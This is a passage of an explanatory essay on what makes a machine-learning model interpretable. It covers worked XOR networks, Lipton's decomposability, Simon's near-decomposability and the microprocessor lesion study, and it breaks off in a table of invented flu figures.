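# What counts as an interpretable model: definitions that understandable parts alone do not satisfy

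## The problem: a system whose every part is understood

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a score or a label. Interpretability is, loosely, the degree to which a person can understand how the model gets from input to output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) builds on a typical definition, the ability to give a human explanations in terms the human understands. No much more precise definition is generally accepted. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that researchers used the word for several distinct ideas, and that many papers called a model interpretable without arguing for it.

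The problem is most severe with neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image generators. Engineers know exactly which calculations a network performs, but hardly any would claim to know how a large one arrives at its answers. This creates a difficulty for the most natural definition, that a model is interpretable when people understand its parts.

### What a neural network computes

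The simplest type, a feedforward network, is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, which becomes the next layer's input. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer produces one number in that layer's output. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's weights form a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, so one matrix multiplication computes all of the layer's weighted sums. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

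ReLU looks too simple to matter. Without some such function, though, the layers would collapse into one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* of their textbook *Deep Learning*, show the cost on a tiny task called XOR ("exclusive or"), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting single weighted sum gives 0.5 for all four possible inputs, which is useless. A network with two hidden units gets all four right:

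$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y = h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit $h_1$ counts how many inputs are 1. The unit $h_2$ is zero unless both inputs are 1. The output is $h_1$, minus 2 when both inputs are 1. This fully explains the network, and a reader can check it in a minute with simple arithmetic. The network has nine parameters, six in the hidden layer and three in the output layer, and two of the nine are zero.

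Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote those numbers down by hand. In practice, engineers train a network instead. They start with small random weights, feed the network examples, and measure the error. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats many times. The textbook notes that training would usually not produce such clean whole numbers.

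Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, show what it produces instead. Their task is "if x then y else z": the output should equal y when x is 1 and z when x is 0. Set by hand, the two hidden units are max(0, x + y − 1), which means "x and y", and max(0, z − x), which means "z and not x". A network of the same shape, after 10,000 passes through the examples, ended up with this:

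$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2.47x + 0.0000236y - 2.74z + 2.74)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z - 3.84)$$
$$\text{output} = \text{sigmoid}(-4.42h_1 + 6.64h_2 + 4.95)$$

The sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The trained network has eleven parameters and is right to within 1% on every input. With some patience, one can work out why. The final sum starts at 4.95, which means "yes". The unit $h_1$ is positive except when x is 0 and z is 1, and it pushes the answer towards "no". The unit $h_2$ grows large only when x and y are both 1, and it pushes the answer back towards "yes". But none of this is visible in the weights taken one at a time, and another training run can give quite different weights. Poole and Mackworth comment that even for a network this small, it is difficult to explain why it works.

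### The same parts, billions of times over

A slightly more practical network from the same chapter classifies handwritten digits. It takes 784 pixel values, has 512 hidden units, ten outputs and 407,050 parameters, and labels 97.0% of unseen images correctly. Looking at one parameter per second without sleeping, a person would finish in under five days. Large language models, which compute a probability for each possible next piece of a text, have billions of parameters, and each billion would take the same person about 32 years. These models also have components that let one word in a passage affect how another is processed, but those components too consist of matrix multiplications and short fixed functions.

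Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, describes the inside of AI systems as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" and acknowledges that nobody can explain precisely why a system produces certain words rather than others. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have a complete description of a trained network, since they have every weight and elementary operation and can inspect any quantity inside it. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing worked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise write that researchers understand each part but not the system. They also cite cases where researchers have found trained networks running genuine algorithms, so the ignorance isn't total.

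Under the natural definition, taken literally, a model is interpretable if and only if people can understand each of its components, meaning they know what each one calculates. The XOR network meets this definition because it consists of two small matrices and ReLU. So does the language model, which consists of many large matrices and a few fixed functions. The obvious difference between the two is their size, which the definition does not limit.

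Probably nobody would defend the definition in this bare form. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) comes close, holding that the only way to create an interpretable model is to start with interpretable components. This makes interpretable components necessary but leaves open whether they are enough. Lipton's condition of decomposability requires an intuitive explanation of every input, parameter and calculation, which is more than knowing the arithmetic. Networks often fail this condition because, as *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes, their internal variables typically have no interpretation at all. The bare version is still a useful baseline, because anyone with a better definition should be able to point to what it adds.

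### Two ways to satisfy a definition for nothing

The definition by parts is trivial for models, in that every model satisfies it. A definition can also be trivial for explanations, in that every proposed explanation of a given model satisfies it. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the other.

The XOR network shows how a test of explanations can be too permissive. Suppose an explanation is an algorithm, and it counts as correct if it gives the right outputs and some translation exists from the network's hidden values to the algorithm's intermediate steps. One researcher proposes that the network computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and answers yes when only the first is true. A colleague proposes that it computes "neither input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and answers yes when both statements are false. Both explanations pass the test, because $h_1 > 0$ can be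 translated as "at least one input is 1" for the first and $h_1 = 0$ as "neither input is 1" for the second, with $h_2 > 0$ translated as "both inputs are 1" for each.

The test still rejects some accounts. An account on which the hidden layer records *which* input was 1 fails, because the hidden values are (1, 0) in either case and no translation can recover which input it was. But in a larger network, the hidden layer may take a different set of values for every possible input. Those values then determine the input, and the input determines every intermediate step of any deterministic algorithm run on it. So a translation always exists, however contorted, and every such algorithm with the right outputs passes. To rule any of them out, the test must limit which translations are allowed.

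If a model is interpretable when it has an explanation that passes a given test, then a test that accepts every explanation makes every model interpretable, but so can a test that rejects some explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the straightforward explanation of a network as the full record of its calculations on a given input. Every network has one. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they grant that this record meets all their conditions for a valid explanation but deny that it is a good one, because they want explanations that are compact and framed in terms of what the network has learned. A test that the record passes may well reject false accounts of the same network, but every network will still have an explanation that passes.

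In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define a function as interpretable to a user if the user, given the inputs in familiar terms, reaches the same results as the function. For any function, some possible user and some translation of the inputs will satisfy this definition, and they openly accept the consequence: "In principle, any function is interpretable." They reply that interpretability is relative to a user and comes in degrees. That seems fair as long as the user is named, because the claim that a model is interpretable has no content without one.

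### What the word is said of, and who relies on it

Some of the confusion arises because people call several different things interpretable. They may mean a component, such as a matrix or a single unit, or a whole model. They may mean an explanation, which can easily be understandable to a person without being true of the model, or the reverse. They may also mean a model relative to a person; the XOR network, for example, is transparent to someone who can add and subtract but opaque to a small child. People also use the word for the training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well, but understanding the code is not the same as understanding the trained network. Claims about networks go wrong when they confuse these meanings, most often by treating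 a model as interpretable because its components are.

The definition of interpretability affects real decisions. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as its reason for using logistic regression, which is a weighted sum passed through a sigmoid. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) claims the same property for a neural network. Writing in 2016, Lipton described new European Union rules under which people affected by an algorithm's decision would have a right to an explanation, and noted that nobody had settled how to prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". If understandable parts were enough to explain a decision, a lender could comply by handing over a list of matrices.

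Lipton cites a medical case from earlier work that shows why people want interpretable models. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk. Someone who understood the model might have caught this problem, which a high accuracy score would not have revealed.

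Researchers also need the definition to know whether they are making progress. Government bodies do this work as well as companies and universities; Ayonrinde, for example, wrote from the UK AI Security Institute. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe a field that has grown rapidly amid mounting concern about how little of its work has had practical impact. Without a settled definition of interpretability, funders can hardly tell whether the work they pay for is making models more interpretable.

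### Eight test cases

A definition is easiest to judge on fixed examples. These eight run from the trivial to the enormous.

| Case | What it is | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 3 named inputs | A credit score that is a weighted sum of debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts | 3 weights and a bias |
| Linear model, 10,000 inputs | The same kind of formula with 10,000 terms | 10,000 weights and a bias |
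| Small decision tree | A flow chart of yes/no questions ("is diastolic blood pressure over 150?") ending in leaves, each of which holds a prediction | 7 questions, 8 leaves |
| Decision tree with a million leaves | The same kind of flow chart | 999,999 questions, of which any one case meets about 20 if the tree is balanced |
| Lookup table | A list of every possible input with its output | 4 rows for XOR; about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels |
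| XOR network | The network worked through above | 9 parameters |
| Large trained language model | A network trained to predict text | Billions of parameters |
| Random network | A network of the same shape as the language model, with weights drawn at random and no training | The same number |

The three-input linear model, the small tree and the XOR network seem interpretable if anything is, and the language model seems not to be, at least for now. People disagree about the rest. Many consider linear models and decision trees interpretable as a class, but Lipton disagrees, because a deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, may be less transparent than a compact network. The lookup table is hard to classify because each row is easy to understand but the whole table may be far too long to read. The random network serves as a control. It has the same kinds of component as the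 language model but has learned nothing, so a definition that treats the two alike for the same reasons depends on the architecture and not on anything learned in training.

### What may fairly be asked of a definition

A definition of an interpretable model must exclude some models. If it relies on explanations, it must also exclude some explanations that give the right outputs. The definition by parts fails this requirement because it counts every network on the list as interpretable.

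A definition should also classify the clear cases correctly. This requirement is less strict, because our judgments about those cases are intuitions, which a good enough argument can overturn. But it would take a very good argument to justify a definition that counts the XOR network as uninterpretable or today's language models as interpretable.

Someone also has to be able to check whether a model is interpretable. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that existing definitions don't explain how to test for interpretability or design for it. They start from agreement between user and model on every input, which can be very hard to check. For the 10-by-10 image, a full check has to cover all 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows of the lookup table, which would take some forty trillion years at a billion rows a second.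 Checking a sample is quick but proves nothing about the remaining inputs. They therefore look for a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything relevant to the task, and check agreement on those. The definition by parts is easy to check, because one only has to read through the list of operations, but that alone doesn't make it a good definition.

Finally, a definition should specify for whom the model is interpretable, and for what purpose. In the 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues make interpretability depend on the user, so a person who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* proposes a framework in which domain experts in each industry write a list of constraints, and a model counts as interpretable only if it meets all of them. This gives a definite answer for a specific audience, but it relies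 entirely on the experts. If their list is lax, models that the definition should exclude would qualify.

The reasons for wanting to understand a model vary at least as much as the people who want to understand it. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a rejected loan applicant who wants to know the reason in order to contest a flawed premise. An explanation of that decision might be enough for the applicant, but a hospital worried about the asthma problem needs to know how the model treats a whole class of patients. Orgad and colleagues take the focus on purpose furthest and would judge interpretability research by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. But this is a standard for research, and a finding could meet it while most of the model remained as opaque as before.

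In their 2025 paper, Barbiero and colleagues quote a more pessimistic view from a textbook by Kevin Murphy, that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. That may be true, but the demands above don't require a universal definition. A definition that held for one kind of user with one purpose would meet them, provided that some models failed it.

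## Does understanding the parts give understanding of the whole?

The definition by parts lets every network through, yet it keeps its appeal, because there seems to be an argument behind it. For a given person and a given system, the argument runs like this:

1. The person understands each component of the system.
2. The person understands how the components connect.
3. Anyone who understands a system's components and their connections understands the system.
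4. So the person understands the system.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But for an engineer and a language model, the first two premises seem true and the conclusion seems false. Unless one of these impressions is mistaken, the third premise is false.

### From transistors to trained networks

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that interpretability doesn't compose, meaning that someone can take things they know how to interpret, wire them together in a way they understand, and end up with something they can't interpret. He uses himself as an example. He understands transistors, the tiny switches that make up computer chips, and knows how to wire them into a processor and a memory. He knows how to write machine code for that processor, and how to write a compiler, the program that turns a language such as Python into machine code. He can also write,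 train and run a neural network in Python from scratch, but he still doesn't really understand what goes on inside the trained network.

Premise 3 covers every person and every system, so one counterexample refutes it. Knowing the parts can still help. It does on most of Wentworth's ladder, where transistors explain logic gates and logic gates explain processors. This pattern fails at the last level. People designed everything below that level, whereas gradient descent set the weights.

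Wentworth worries about the suggestion to hire ten thousand researchers and have each interpret one small circuit of a network. He points out that nobody expects an AI system to be interpretable because its transistors are. He thinks the central problem is combining the findings into an account of the whole network, which gets harder as the number of pieces grows. He compares this to watching logic gates while a program runs. An observer could confirm that each gate on the chip did nothing suspicious and still have done almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

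### Can the third premise be saved?

Reading a network's weights doesn't help much with understanding the whole. Someone who has read every parameter of the small trained network for "if x then y else z" still has to work out what the parameters do together. So a defender would gain little by objecting that Wentworth doesn't meet premise 2 because he hasn't read the weights, which are the network's connections.

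A better defence is that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and the wiring, so with enough arithmetic anyone could calculate a network's output for any input. This is true, but being able to deduce something isn't the same as grasping it. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Inferring the properties of the whole is "not a trivial matter", he writes, even given the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Someone can therefore believe that the parts determine everything and still have to study the whole in practice. Simon calls such a person an in-principle reductionist and a "pragmatic holist". Premise 3 requires a deduction that people can carry out and follow, and for a large network they can't.

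The word "understand" seems to change its meaning between premise 1, where it means knowing what a component calculates, and the conclusion, where it seems to mean grasping how the system produces its behaviour. Using one meaning throughout doesn't rescue the argument. If "understand" means "know what it calculates", the conclusion is true of every network but means only that someone could run the calculation. If it means "grasp how this contributes to the behaviour of the whole", premise 3 looks much safer, but premise 1 is false of large trained networks, and nobody could establish it without already knowing a great deal about the whole.

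Even in the simple XOR network, someone who fully understands the hidden units still needs to know the final sum to tell what the network computes. The network detects "exactly one input is 1", but neither hidden unit does, and the same two units can be combined to compute other functions. If the output is $h_1 - h_2$ instead of $h_1 - 2h_2$, the network computes "at least one input is 1". If the output is $h_2$ alone, it computes "both inputs are 1". Premise 3 does hold for this network, because there are so few parts to combine that someone who knows the units and the sum can go through all four inputs and see why each answer comes out.

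### What factories and operating systems have

But size alone can't explain why understandable parts can fail to make an understandable whole, because people understand some enormous systems. Ivan Vendrov made this point in reply to Wentworth. He accepts that interpretable parts don't necessarily make an interpretable system, but says people can choose to combine them so that they do. His examples are semiconductor factories with billions of components, military operations involving millions of people, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, with tens of millions of lines of code. He therefore sees this more as an engineering problem than a research problem. He suspects the main difficulty is that equally powerful but uninterpretable systems may be much easier to build.

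The examples are good, but they share features that premise 3 doesn't mention. The kernel consists of modules, such as the code that manages memory and the code that reads and writes to a disk. Each module interacts with the others through a narrow interface, a short list of the requests it accepts and the results it returns, so a programmer can use the disk code without reading it. People also wrote each module to do a job they had described beforehand, so if it does something else, that counts as a fault and somebody can look for it.

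Probably no single person understands all of the kernel, either. Its developers understand it together, each knowing one area well and the rest through its interfaces. Whether this counts as understanding the system depends on what the understanding is for. It is enough for repairs, because someone can find the reason when the disk code fails. It would be less useful to someone who needed to predict how twenty modules would behave together in conditions nobody had planned for.

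Simon's paper gives a way to state the condition precisely. Write $r_{ij}$ for the strength of the interaction between parts $i$ and $j$, and sort the parts into groups. The system is nearly decomposable if

$$|r_{ij}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to different groups,}$$

where ε is small compared with the interactions inside the groups. Two things follow for a system that changes over time. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each group depends on the others only "in an aggregate way", so the details of what happens inside them don't matter to it.

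Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and flimsy partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. Heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ at a rate of $r_{ij}$ per degree of temperature difference. His illustration has eight cubicles in three rooms, with a rate of 100 between neighbours in the same room and 1 or 2 through a room wall. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is about equally warm. Once the rooms have settled, an observer can learn as much from three thermometers, one in each room, as from eight.

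A feedforward network runs through its layers once and stops, so the result about short and long runs doesn't carry over directly, but the idea behind it does. Premise 3 becomes plausible if it says that a person understands a system when they know what each module does and what passes between the modules, provided that little passes between them and that there are few enough modules to keep in mind. If there are too many, they must themselves group into larger modules in the same way. In Simon's parable, a watchmaker builds watches of 1,000 parts out of subassemblies of about ten pieces, ten of which make a larger subassembly, and so on. The parable is about surviving interruptions, but the same structure also makes the watch easier to learn, because a student has 111 assemblies to study and none has more than about ten pieces.

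Simon ties the property to comprehension. We can study how two nations deal with each other without following the dealings of every citizen of one with every citizen of the other. He suggests that important complex systems without this structure, if they exist, may largely escape our understanding, because following their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. Vanishingly few imaginable systems have this structure, he says, though he thinks it is common in nature. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, finds this a little optimistic. He argues that the connections that cut across the groups are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. A weak connection may matter a lot if it tips something over a threshold, and ReLU has a threshold at zero.

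A large system can be understood even if it isn't nearly decomposable. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 linear neurons whose pattern of connections confines its activity to six dimensions. Six numbers are therefore enough to describe what all 5,000 neurons are doing. There is no need to divide the network into weakly connected groups, because the simplicity is a property of the whole network and is hard to see in any one neuron. So near-decomposability helps to make premise 3 true, but a system without it may still have some other short description.

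The wiring of trained networks doesn't suggest that they have the kernel's modular structure. In the handwritten-digit network, every hidden unit receives every pixel, and every output receives every hidden unit. Modules could still exist, since many of the connection weights could be close to zero, but they don't seem to coincide with the pieces that engineers have names for. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, layers or attention heads (the components that let one word affect how the network processes another). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that individual parameters also often fail to match any clear function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms, but allows that such mechanisms may not exist.

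*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) says that if a model is decomposed badly, even perfect descriptions of the parts won't add up to a complete explanation of its overall behaviour. The paper requires parts that a person can describe one at a time and whose composition equals the whole. The second requirement can't be verified by inspecting the parts one by one.

### A chip with every transistor known

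Even when a system has modules, a person may know every part and connection without identifying those modules. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the silicon and traced its 3,510 switching transistors and all their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the console's original games, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire, a level of detail no neuroscientist has for a brain.

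"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to recordings of the chip's activity. A chip is a useful test because the correct explanation is already known. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other modules, such as the arithmetic unit, which can add the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). Then the processor fetches the next instruction. Electrical engineering students learn this account, which hardly mentions individual transistors.

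One of the methods was the lesion study, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into a permanent "on" state, and checked whether the game still got as far as drawing its first picture. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, 200 stopped two of them, and 186 stopped only one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

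The 186 transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails without one of them if it happens to need that operation while starting up. They are not Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, although the result makes them look that way. Deleting units from the XOR network would mislead in the same way. The network gets one of the four inputs wrong without $h_2$ and three wrong without $h_1$, but neither result reveals that it works by subtracting one unit from the other.

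The remaining methods also found real patterns in the data without getting close to the textbook account.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type, and the sorting gives no account of how the chip works |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
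| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between pairs, as if each worked alone | Treating them as independent predicts their joint activity very badly |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which is true | In Pitfall, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
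| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its read/write signal | Most of how the chip processes information |

The study has limits. Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while the games started up, with nobody playing, and didn't control which instructions it ran. They acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They blame neuroscientists' current approaches, and don't claim that neuroscientists could never understand the chip.

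Still, the result matters for premise 3. The chip is about as modular as a system can be, and engineers understand it very well. According to Jonas and Kording, they have a name for each module and know which area of silicon it covers and how its outputs depend on its inputs. An analyst with only the transistors and the wiring has everything that premises 1 and 2 require, but the study's methods didn't identify the modules from that information. So even when a system has modules, the person still has to know what they are, and people know the chip's modules because they designed it.

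Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* responds that one could describe what each module of a chip does and use the wiring diagram to combine these into a hierarchical description that would satisfy an engineer. It adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether a hierarchy would summarise the brain at all. People who study trained networks face a similar problem. They can run any experiment they like, as Jonas and Kording could, but they have no designer's diagram to check their answers against. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) examines analyses of networks at several levels, from single neurons to whole layers, and judges that they all contribute useful pieces but fall short of a holistic understanding.

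### Adding the training procedure

Engineers also know how a network came to be. Premise 3 could therefore be weakened to the claim that anyone who understands the components, the connections *and* the process that produced them understands the system. Lillicrap and Kording reject this version too, since they know the training code as well as the weights and still don't understand the processing.

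They think that understanding the whole also requires a compact description. As far as they can tell, people have only ever meaningfully understood things they could describe briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Go seems to be different. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, and instructional books have largely failed to distil one. Individual insights explain little of a game this large. Go has some $10^{1600}$ reasonably likely games by their estimate, and a fact that ruled out half of them would still leave about $10^{1599.7}$.

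Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that researchers could compress a trained network into something short enough to read. They report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that the shrunken networks were no easier for a person to understand. They attribute this to the complexity of the world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones in it. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network has to store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other kinds of object.

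Lillicrap and Kording consider a hopeful comparison with physics. Nobody can describe the state of every atom in a gas, yet we can predict a great deal about the gas from its temperature and pressure. They reply that a few averages work there because the atoms are alike and interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime's experience. They expect the same difficulty with any compact model that is supposed to work in a complicated environment.

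The argument is strong against a short description that reproduces everything a network does, but weaker against a short description of *how* the network does it. A person can understand how a telephone directory works without knowing any of the numbers in it, because the lookup method is compact even though the contents aren't. If a trained network kept its facts about balloons separate from its procedure for using them, someone might understand the procedure without knowing the facts. Whether networks separate the two is an open empirical question, and their dense wiring gives some reason to doubt it. Lillicrap and Kording separate compact principles from incompressible data, but their principles are the architecture and the learning rules. They leave open whether people will ever understand the trained network, and suggest that it might even be possible to prove that people can't.

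They would count it as success if a programmer, given a good enough intermediate language for describing networks, could write a powerful image classifier directly, without training. The XOR network passes this test, since its weights in the textbook were written by hand. The test is demanding, and someone might well explain a network's decisions without being able to build an equally good network from scratch. But it is a useful check on claims of understanding, because describing the parts is not enough to pass it.

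Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscientists should, for now, study how brains learn rather than how they work once they have learned. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more supportive of studying trained systems. It presents a theory of training as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the algorithms inside trained networks. The hope is that the theory will explain how and why these algorithms form. Knowing how an algorithm formed could well help people find it, but it wouldn't tell a rejected loan applicant which features of the application counted against them.

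### Is it the matrices or the task?

The explanations so far concern how the parts combine, but the forum essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that AI systems are hard to understand because of the domain they learn from. It is responding to the common complaint that these systems are opaque because they consist of huge matrices, and that researchers should therefore build them from something else. An image network builds up detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. Text covers everything that people can discuss, including things that don't exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent a great deal. The essay treats it as obvious that any other kind of model that predicted all human writing as well as GPT-4 would be no simpler. It also points out that researchers have fully worked out some small networks that are made of matrices too.

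If this is right, insisting on better parts would not repair the definition by parts. The test cases partly support this. The XOR network is easy to understand even though it has matrices, while nobody could understand the decision tree with a million leaves, which has only yes/no questions. According to one reply in the discussion, it seems that any ReLU network can be converted into a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, though the tree may be extremely large. Replacing matrices with questions would make every part more familiar but could make the whole even harder to follow.

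But the task can't be the full explanation either. The hand-written and trained networks for "if x then y else z" have the same trivial task and the same shape, yet a reader can see at once what the hand-written one does and has to puzzle over the trained one. The extra difficulty must come from the weights that training happened to find. Several commenters on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* make related objections about large models. One says that networks are full of confused and misleading representations that are hard to break into interpretable units. Another says that dense connections make it difficult to verify that one unit has no effect on another. Others recommend building networks from separate modules, with bottlenecks that limit the information passing between them, which is close to designing networks to meet Simon's condition. The essay's author agrees that this would help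 but expects limits on how modular an intelligent system can be.

The task probably sets a minimum length for a model's description. A model that contains a lot of information about the world will need a long description, whatever its parts are made of. How far a particular model's description exceeds that minimum depends on how its parts are arranged, which the designers or the training procedure can partly determine.

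## What it takes to understand a part

Perhaps the definition by parts fails only because it requires too little of each part. Lipton's condition of decomposability is stricter, requiring every input, parameter and calculation to admit an "intuitive explanation". Whether a neural network meets this condition depends on what the phrase means, and Lipton's examples suggest different readings. A node in a decision tree might describe a group of people, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A weight in a linear model might represent the strength of association between an input and the output. But a calculation can also be explained without reference to what it represents. For example, every ReLU unit multiplies, adds up, and replaces a negative total with zero, which most people find intuitive.

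### Operation, role and content

Someone who claims to understand a component may know its operation (what it computes), its role (what it contributes to the model's behaviour) or its content (what its values stand for in the world).

Suppose the XOR network controls the light on a staircase with a switch at each end. An input is 1 when its switch is up, and the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. The operation of the hidden unit $h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is to add the inputs, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with zero. Its role is to cancel $h_1$ when both inputs are 1. In that case $h_1$ is 2, and subtracting $2h_2$ makes the output 0. Its content is that both switches are up.

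A part's operation, content and role can each change while the other two stay the same. If the final sum becomes $h_1 - h_2$, the light comes on when at least one switch is up. The role of $h_2$ is now to reduce a 2 to a 1, but its operation and content haven't changed. If we connect the original network to two smoke detectors instead of switches, $h_2$ means that both detectors have gone off, but its operation and role haven't changed.

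A neuron in a language model typically takes in thousands of numbers, and its operation is a weighted sum followed by a fixed function. An engineer can state this without looking at the weights. Finding the neuron's role requires tracing how its output affects later components and, through them, the probabilities of the next words. Finding its content requires working out what the passages that activate it have in common. A researcher might notice that a neuron is active on legal documents and conclude that it stands for law, when it responds to long sentences or Latin phrases. Even if the researcher is right about the content, the neuron's role would still be unknown, because later layers might hardly use its output.

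| Component | Operation | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ in the staircase network | Adds the inputs, subtracts 1, removes negatives | Cancels $h_1$ when both inputs are 1 | Both switches are up |
| Weight on late payments in a credit score | Multiplies the number of late payments by a constant | Sets how far each late payment lowers the score | An association between late payments and failing to repay |
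| Neuron in a trained language model | Weighted sum, then a fixed function | Unknown until someone traces its effects | Unknown, and possibly nothing that people have a word for |
| Neuron in a random network | Weighted sum, then a fixed function | Affects the output, but not as part of anything learned | None from training, though it may match a concept by chance |

We can read a component's operation from the architecture, but not its role. Describing the role of $h_2$ as arithmetic, for example by saying that it adds −2 times its value to the final sum, only restates the operation of the next component. An account of a role has to mention something the model does, such as keeping the light off when both switches are up, and such an account can be wrong.

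Content may be the hardest to establish. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* reports that Freiesleben and colleagues argue against assuming that networks learn human concepts. A unit may be active whenever a concept is present without playing the role in the network that the concept plays in human reasoning. They add that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, makes a network less likely to store a concept in any single neuron.

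If an intuitive explanation only has to state the operation, decomposability adds just one requirement to the definition by parts, which is that the inputs need explanations too. Lipton points out that this requirement disqualifies some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. A linear model whose ten inputs are called v1 to v10 would fail, even though anyone can see how much each input affects the result. If the explanation also has to give roles or content, the XOR network still passes, but today's language models don't.

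Lipton also warns against accepting decomposability blindly, even for linear models, because their weights can depend on which other inputs the modeller included. His example is the association between flu risk and vaccination, which might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. Invented figures show how this happens:

| Group | Vaccinated | Catch flu | Unvaccinated | Catch flu |
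|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Healthy | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

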